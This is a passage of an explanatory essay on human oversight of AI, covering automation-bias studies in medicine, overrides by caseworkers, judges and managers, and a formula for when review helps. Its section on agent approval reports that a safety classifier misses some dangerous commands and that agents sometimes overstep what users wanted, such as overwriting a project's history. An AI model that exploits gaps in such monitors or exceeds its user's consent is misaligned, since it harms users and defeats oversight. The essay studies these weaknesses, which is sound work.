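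Bainbridge thought designers should make automatic systems fail obviously but not more often, since operators would stop trusting a system that failed more often. A controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control, and an AI system that gets worse gradually poses the same danger.

### An AI system that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with medical training would notice such a decline. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 37.5 per cent were final-year medical students. Another 40 per cent were resident physicians, who practise under supervision, and 23 per cent were experienced doctors.

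Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation tests, but they had set the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten trials, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

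Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened first, gave an answer, rated their confidence in it, and could change the answer after seeing the recommendation. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

Participants' average accuracy with the AI system fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the system, which scored 90 per cent. In the other three, they were more accurate than the system but less accurate than people were without it. The measure of unaided accuracy comes from the first answers of the group that answered before seeing the recommendation, and it did not fall significantly at any point.

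The last block most clearly shows how well people caught errors. Every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only if they rejected the recommendation, which they did 58 per cent of the time. The mismatched pictures didn't make the task noticeably harder on their own, because participants gave their first answers in that block using the same pictures. But the mismatch may have made people more willing to defer to the system, and Schlicker and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from that of the system's errors.

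Only six of the 48 participants volunteered afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said so. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04, and sooner. In the group that answered first, confidence fell even in their initial answers, which were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a system advertised as 96 per cent accurate began to doubt themselves. If so, these disagreements made the system's fault harder to notice.

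Answering first did not improve accuracy. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52 per cent and the other group scored 65 per cent. This is only weak evidence that answering first lowers accuracy, because the difference is just over one recording per person and scores varied widely within each group of 24.

The experiment also differed from clinical practice. Participants worked in a quiet setting, with no patient present and little information beyond the sound. The system's performance declined quickly and always in the same order, so the researchers cannot rule out that the order affected the results. Real faults may be subtler or intermittent, and busy doctors would probably find them harder to spot.

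### What experience protects against

Nearly half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants had no professional experience. The researchers found that experience made no difference to their results, but their sample included only 11 experienced doctors. An earlier experiment with specialists did find a difference.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81 and 25 per cent, and for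 inexperienced ones 80 and 20 per cent.

These figures overstate what would happen in a clinic because, as Sánchez notes, AI systems there are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and mistakes have consequences. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers also acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read, so not all of the drop can be attributed to automation bias. The differences between the groups are more informative because all the radiologists saw the same images.

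*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable without AI and 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers.

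Experience seems to help when it gives reviewers a firm opinion to compare with the recommendation. Knowing about AI may be less useful. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, could consult a language model on six written cases. Physicians who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

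### Rejecting advice that is right

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave five American cardiologists 200 echocardiograms (ultrasound examinations of the heart). For 100 of them, an expert panel had agreed that the patient had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Each cardiologist read every examination in two sessions at least four weeks apart, once with an AI system's assessment and once without.

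The system flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists identified 79.4 per cent of them without the system and 83.8 per cent with it, an improvement that was not statistically significant. Even with correct flags, they missed about one severe case in six. No cardiologist consistently accepted the system's assessment, and one did not improve with its help.

Most of the missed patients had a low gradient, meaning that the pressure difference across the narrowed valve was smaller than doctors expect in severe disease. Diagnosing these patients depends on other measurements. The cardiologists identified 66 per cent of low-gradient cases without AI and 72 per cent with it, compared with 94 and 97 per cent of high-gradient cases. They made least use of the system in the low-gradient cases, where they most needed it, which Playford and colleagues attribute to entrenched reporting habits and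 a lack of trust.

The cardiologists had some reason for caution, however. The system also flagged 18 of the 50 patients whose stenosis the panel considered moderate, so somebody who accepted every flag would have found all the severe cases but wrongly added those 18. The cardiologists were also new to the system and could not have known that it would miss no severe cases. The company that makes the system sponsored the study and employs one of the researchers. Still, the cardiologists did make some use of the system, because their average reading time fell from 6.0 to 4.5 minutes.

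This result complicates the advice to be more sceptical of AI. Being equally sceptical of every recommendation would have helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study with the 12 wrong suggestions and hurt them with the other 28. Reviewers need a way to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Whether review improves results overall depends on how often they recognise each kind, and a later section gives the formula.

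### Making reviewers think first

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from *To Trust or to Think*, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. Participants had to find the ingredient in each meal with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to request it. Another group had no AI.

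When the system was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those in the three forcing designs and 49 per cent for those without AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the meals, participants found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing, 56 per cent with an immediate suggestion and 42 per cent without AI. Forcing helped when the system was wrong but made no difference overall, so it probably also led people to reject some good suggestions.

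The participants who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so an office that chose the screen design its officers preferred might choose badly. The benefits of forcing were also uneven. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly at giving the complete answer, which included both the ingredient and its replacement.

In both this experiment and the heart-sound one, wrong advice left people less accurate than no advice, even when they had to think first. The experiments gave different results on whether making people think first reduces this harm. They also used different comparisons, since Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs, only one of which had people answer first. The difference in tasks may matter more. A heap of rice in a photograph is obvious to anyone who looks for it, so looking longer helps, whereas a faint heart murmur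 can remain doubtful after several hearings. Someone still in doubt has good reason to defer to a system that is supposedly 96 per cent accurate. If this explanation is right, answering first should help a benefits officer more with a late wage payment, which is plain once the officer opens the statement, than with a disputed medical report.

Answering first also leaves a record of what officers think before the model influences them. When a model starts to fail, more of its recommendations should conflict with these first answers, even if every officer then defers to the model and none of them notices a pattern. Someone who can see thousands of files could detect the change. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to find malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. However, answering first takes more time,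 because every file needs a full human judgement.

### Reasons and probabilities on the screen

Developers often add explanations to help reviewers spot faulty reasoning. In the food experiment, every suggestion came with an explanation, including those that left participants with a score of 8 per cent. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom study each explanation, because this takes effort, and instead treat its presence as a general sign of competence.

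Some explanations can mislead even a careful reader. Sánchez notes that many methods produce an approximate explanation after the model has made its prediction. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and a slight change in the input can change the explanation. A persuasive explanation can therefore raise people's trust without helping them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

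An accurate explanation can also support a wrong decision. Suppose the model recommends refusal because of "income above the limit in March." That is true, but the officer can see the mistake only by knowing that the money was February's wages, which the explanation leaves out. The explanation still helps if it leads the officer to check the March entries, but it does harm if the officer takes it as proof that someone has already checked them.

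By contrast, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) reports a benefit for four radiologists who sorted 200 cropped images of suspicious breast lesions into benign and malignant. The radiologists could compare what the system displayed with the lesion in front of them, which fits Sánchez's suggestion that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. Because only four radiologists took part, the result needs repeating.

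Another proposal is to show how confident the model is. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Thomas Dratsch recommended displaying the probability of each output. Schlicker and colleagues also favour indicators of uncertainty. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple version by adding a line that gave the system's confidence whenever it was low. Participants who saw this line did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

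A better display might help more, but it would still depend on calibration. If the model is 99 per cent confident that the applicant with the late wage payment is over the limit, showing that figure gives the officer a reason not to open the statement. Confidence displays can direct attention to errors the model makes with low confidence, but a routing rule would already have sent those for review.

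### Whether reviewers keep the skill to disagree

All these remedies assume that the reviewer can do the task unaided. Bainbridge doubted that this would last, because skills deteriorate without use. An operator who has spent years monitoring a process may no longer be experienced at running it by the time it fails. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack this experience.

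The most prominent recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for 28 years on average.

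Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who often work with AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, and that the extra workload could explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists.

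The researchers also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest detection rate before AI, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. The decline persisted after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for how rushed the doctors were.

In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI. This was also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The software may have made up for part of a real loss of skill. Alternatively, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If the loss of skill is real, randomised trials of such software may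 exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group may have been performing below their former standard.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting gain or loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors, who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the rate after AI was almost the same as the rate before it.

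*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent but does not discuss how the two studies it compares differ. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors after AI had been removed. A lapse of attention that comes from expecting help could appear in the first situation and disappear in the second. Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian study is also a weak test for experienced doctors, who found no more polyps with AI than without it and so may never have relied on it. Its margin of error does not rule out a modest loss of skill.

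The Polish situation is closer to a benefits office, where officers see the model's recommendation on most days and have to notice themselves when it is wrong. Neither study lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's worry about people who have never worked without the machine.

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, adding, "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." A benefits office could do this cheaply by giving each officer a few files a day without a recommendation. If somebody checked those files carefully, the office would also learn how often its officers are wrong without the model's influence.

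## How people override recommendations and approve agents' actions

An officer who notices the late wage payment helps the applicant only if someone then changes the decision, and the office may have made that difficult. A manager may have to countersign every approval that goes against the model's recommendation, or the officer may have six more files to finish before lunch.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat noticing and acting as separate parts of a control loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to step in, intervenes, and then watches what the intervention changed. Monitoring fails if the relevant signs never reach the overseer, or if the overseer overlooks or misreads them. To intervene, the overseer needs permission, skill, the willingness to act, and an option that would work in the time available.

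A benefits officer could intervene in five ways, each with its own requirements.

| Intervention | In the benefits office | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The officer declines to sign the recommended refusal | Authority to disagree with the model |
| Edit | The officer moves the late wages from March to February and recalculates | The original bank statement and time to read it |
| Escalate | The officer passes the file to a senior colleague | A colleague with the time and power to decide |
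| Halt | Someone stops all refusals until engineers have checked the model | Authority over the whole system, and acceptance of the delay |
| Reverse | The office restores a benefit after the refusal letter has gone out | A record of the decision, and harm that the office can still undo |

Authority over one file is much easier to grant than authority over the system. If a large employer starts paying late, an officer can overturn 40 wrong refusals one by one without fixing the fault that will cause the next 40. Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which a radiologist corrects a single report, while a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected condition and reports the problem to the vendor. This works only if the radiologist can tell the clinical lead about the error. Adding people also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to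 a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become too diffuse between the two.

The officer also needs information that does not come from the model. Someone who sees only the model's summary may distrust it but has nothing to correct it with. The officer must also be able to disagree without penalty. An office penalizes overrides when it requires written reasons for them but not for agreement, or when it ranks officers by files closed per day.

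### Whose overrides help

Three studies of real workplaces measured what people did with the power to override, and they seem to disagree.

The most encouraging evidence comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to send a social worker to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was above a set threshold, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the model wrong values, often zeros in place of real history, which nobody could ethically have done as an experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*,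 recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and corrected versions.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching errors when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these decisions. Social workers offered services in more than half of the cases they visited that had been scored too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other cases they visited in that range.

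"Wrong" in this study means different from what the model would have calculated with the right data, so a wrong score may still have been right about the child. Workers also still investigated most of the cases that carried the label by mistake. Nothing suggests that they had discovered the fault, but they could read the records themselves, had learned to do so before the tool existed, and seem to have reached sensible conclusions anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and training explain much of the result, although they could not test either explanation.

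Bail judges fare much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or be rearrested before trial, then recommends release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

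A judge might override the algorithm simply because they want to release more people. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20 per cent. If the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, and 12 of them had missed court or been arrested again, the rate would have been 15 per cent, so the judge's choices added five percentage points. Some of the algorithm's 80 are people the judge detained, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

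By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues' 2025 journal version reports the same 90-10 split.

The better judges differed from the others in their use of facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The better judges had no more experience than the others, and they overrode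 the algorithm about as often and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

Hiring managers resemble the weaker judges. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. Hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, for example, counted as an exception. Among the 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Early departures matter to these firms because the median worker stays 99 days and spends the first weeks in paid training. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the exceptions did not bring in more productive workers either.

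The data do not include job offers, so a manager would wrongly appear to have overruled the test if every applicant it rated green turned the job down. The study also compares managers with one another, so some individual exceptions may have been wise. The version Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018 keeps their conclusion that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more.

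The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers departed more often from bad scores than from good ones, while the other two studies asked whether departures improved the outcome on average. The hotline workers may have departed more often from bad scores without improving outcomes on average, since nobody measured whether their overrides would have been better than the recommendations of a tool that was working properly.

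The kind of information people had probably explains much of the remaining difference. In Allegheny County, the tool had a corrupted copy of the records but the workers had the originals, so a careful reader could see that a family's history was not zero. The judges generally decided from the risk report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Hiring managers also had interviews, but an interview gives an impression of an applicant and seldom reveals a faulty input to a test. The judges and managers were also forecasting behaviour with poor feedback. For example, a judge never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved on release.

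The late wage payment resembles the Allegheny cases, since the officer can find the fact that the model got wrong. If the same officer overrode a prediction that an applicant would soon find work, the bail study would be the better guide. An office might sensibly let officers correct facts freely but ask for a second opinion when they override a forecast. The hotline's requirement for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged weak overrides, but it may equally have discouraged good ones, which would help explain why workers accepted so many mistaken labels.

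In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge who overrides a recommendation to detain lacks that protection. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Override rates therefore partly reflect how exposed to blame people feel, and an office that sees few overrides can't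 assume that its officers agree with the model.

### When the output is an action

A recommendation to refuse an application has no effect until an officer signs it, but an agent can act before an officer has checked its work. An agent working for the benefits office might request bank records, update the file and email the applicant. An officer who spots an error an hour later can't unsend the email. Rejecting, editing or escalating an action is useful only before the agent takes it. Afterwards, the office has to try to reverse the action, which may not be possible.

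A cautious way to supervise an agent is to require a person's approval before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, began this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, the agent asked the user to approve or reject every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

The number of prompts grows with the work the agent does, even when there is no more to decide. Suppose an officer's agent asks permission 200 times a day. At 15 seconds each, reading them properly takes 50 minutes a day. If one action in 1,000 would do harm, the officer meets, on average, one harmful request in a five-day week, among 999 harmless ones. These are Bainbridge's conditions for losing vigilance. Each prompt also irritates the officer by interrupting the work the agent was supposed to speed up.

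Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so even a perfectly attentive user would have a high approval rate, and judging whether users are careless requires knowing how they respond to dangerous commands.

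Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that ordinary users could be several times more careful and still approve most dangerous commands.

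Prompting users too often can also lead them to turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users had written rules letting some shell commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

### Approval by risk

Approval by risk level is meant to save the user's attention for the actions that need it. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent can read and search files without asking, because neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project, where the user can undo edits with version control (a system that keeps earlier versions). Most other actions, such as running shell commands or contacting outside services, go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one.

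The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the testers' experiment. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. People also find it hard to judge how far consent extends, but the user has the advantage of knowing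 what they meant.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. This moves the user from in the loop to on the loop for most consequential actions, because the agent proceeds unless the classifier or the user stops it. It has the same weakness as routing by confidence, since users hear about some of the actions the classifier blocks but are not asked about those it wrongly allows. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

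### Review after a batch

The agent can also finish a whole task and then present it for review. Mitchell and colleagues favour showing the user all the related changes together, since a line of code that looks harmless alone may look wrong beside the others. Reviewing finished work suits changes to a draft or a copy, but the user has to approve payments and emails before the agent sends them.

People seem to engage more when they review larger units of work. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A rejection does not necessarily mean the user caught an error, because users may change their minds when they see a plan. They may also rely too much on a plan they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what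 the agent would do.

Software companies already work largely in batches. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that, earlier in 2026, Google said AI generated 75 per cent of its new code and developers then reviewed it. The figure doesn't show how much of that code the developers rejected or rewrote, or whether they are heavily involved in deciding what a change should be. They may be, even if they would approve nearly every separate command without much thought.

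### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better prompts will not be enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, someone using an agent is trying to get a job done while also judging whether each step is safe, and the plans, commands and results arrive faster than anyone can read them. People therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting code that passes its tests. As they do less of the underlying work, they lose the skill they would need to check it. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, tired users' approvals will teach the agent to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user's review even shallower.

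The evidence is stronger for some steps in this chain than for others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, at least within a single session. The colonoscopy studies leave it unclear whether there is a lasting loss of skill. The training loop is a plausible prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". It would happen only if developers used approvals in training without checking them against a better measure of whether the action was right.

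Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people's habits can. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because tired people don't read them. They dispute the claim that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has yet demonstrated such agents and training on users' preferences can reward the agreeable, fluent answers that weaken scrutiny.

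The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include asking users to record a view before seeing the agent's, limiting what an agent may do without permission, and rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. They also propose "canaries", errors that an organisation plants in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's swapped prompt was in effect a canary. In response to such failures, Anthropic handed most approvals to a classifier, while Mitchell and colleagues want employers to give reviewers breaks, training and targets that don't reward speed. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show which approach works better, because it compared the classifier with people clicking through ordinary prompts, not with reviewers who had this support. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to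 satisfy the measure.

Faas and colleagues studied eight statistics tutors who, for a term, had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. At the first workshop, tutors called the work tiring and tedious, although they found the workload manageable. One said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

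In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save some for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had written. Tutors liked the filter, which let them choose more interesting cases, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. After the changes, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. Yet all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so, perhaps because the sharing page had made them notice what was missing.

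These results are suggestive at best, because the study had eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks on the new interface. Faas and colleagues also studied the quality of the work and did not test whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's errors. Their most useful finding is that tutors noticed they were giving contradictory feedback, with one seeing a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another, and asked for a common standard, which the redesign could not provide. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but the teaching staff have to decide how the assistant should behave. Likewise, if two benefits officers disagree about whether February's wages count as March income, redesigning the screen will not settle which of them should override the model.

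## When human review improves the quality of the output

Researchers usually judge human-in-the-loop AI by the quality of its final output. For the benefits office, this means asking whether decisions are better when officers review the AI's recommendations than they would be if every recommendation took effect unread. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of applications the office decides correctly.

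### Corrections and new mistakes

Accuracy after review depends on the model's own accuracy (a), the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects (the correction rate, d), and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones (the wrongful override rate, f).

An application can end up with the right decision in two ways. Either the model was right and the officer left its recommendation alone, which happens in a(1 − f) of all files, or the model was wrong and the officer corrected it, which happens in (1 − a)d of them. Adding the two gives:

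accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Without review, accuracy would be a. Review therefore helps only when the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

(1 − a)d > af

Suppose the model is right on 90 per cent of applications, and officers correct 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly change 5 per cent of its correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 applications, officers correct 40 of the model's 100 errors but introduce 45 new ones among the 900 it got right. Review therefore lowers accuracy slightly, from 90 to 89.5 per cent. Although officers are eight times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one, they see nine times as many right ones.

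These officers would cancel out their corrections if they wrongly overrode just 40 of the 900 correct recommendations, or about 4.4 per cent. If the model were right 99 per cent of the time, it would make ten mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and officers would correct four. They would then cancel out those corrections if they wrongly overrode just four of the other 990, or about 0.4 per cent.

By the same condition, if d and f are fixed, review helps only while the model's accuracy, a, is below d/(d + f), which is 89 per cent for these officers. Dratsch and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with radiologists. For the most experienced, d was about 0.46 and f about 0.18, so their review would improve on a system that was less than 72 per cent accurate. For the inexperienced radiologists, the limit would be 50 per cent. Both limits may be too low, because the mammograms with wrong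 suggestions may have been unusually hard to read.

The formula applies to the files officers see, so routing can change the result. On the 100 doubtful files in the earlier example, the model was right 70 per cent of the time. With the same d and f, review would raise accuracy on those files to 78.5 per cent, and officers could spoil up to 17 per cent of the correct recommendations before review lowered accuracy. The gain would be smaller if officers corrected a smaller share of the errors on difficult files than on easy ones.

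### What happens as models improve

A more accurate model leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to correct. If a model is 99 per cent accurate, even a perfect reviewer could improve its accuracy by only one percentage point.

Wilson and colleagues go further and warn that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. This does not follow from the formula if d and f stay the same. With the office's figures, raising the model's accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent raises accuracy after review from 89.5 to about 94.5 per cent. However, review now lowers accuracy by about 4.5 points compared with using the model alone, up from half a point.

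However, d and f would probably change. Officers who find that the model is nearly always right may override it less often, which lowers f, but they may also read files less carefully, which lowers d. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so the cost of checking very accurate output can rise. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. If an officer approves everything, d and f are both zero, and the office pays for a review that doesn't change the model's accuracy.

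The number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI to develop them. If better screening halves the agency's error rate over the same period, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

Review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. Suppose the 40 mistakes that officers correct are all refusals of people entitled to support, and each would have cost $3,000 in debt, hardship and appeals. Suppose also that the 45 new mistakes are all approvals of people over the income limit, and each costs $500 before the office recovers the money. Review then prevents $120,000 of harm and causes $22,500. After paying $20 a file for the officers' time, the office is $77,500 better off. If the costs of the two kinds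 of mistake were reversed, review would leave it $135,000 worse off.

In general, review pays when

(1 − a)d × the cost of a mistake it corrects > af × the cost of a mistake it introduces + the cost of a review

An office can use this to decide which kinds of output to review and how many. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents and concludes that a single confidence threshold is generally not the best choice when errors in different fields have different consequences. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) separates a reviewer's errors into misses and false alarms so that each can have its own cost. It also proves that if an office starts with the cases where review is expected to save the most, each further review saves no more than the one before.

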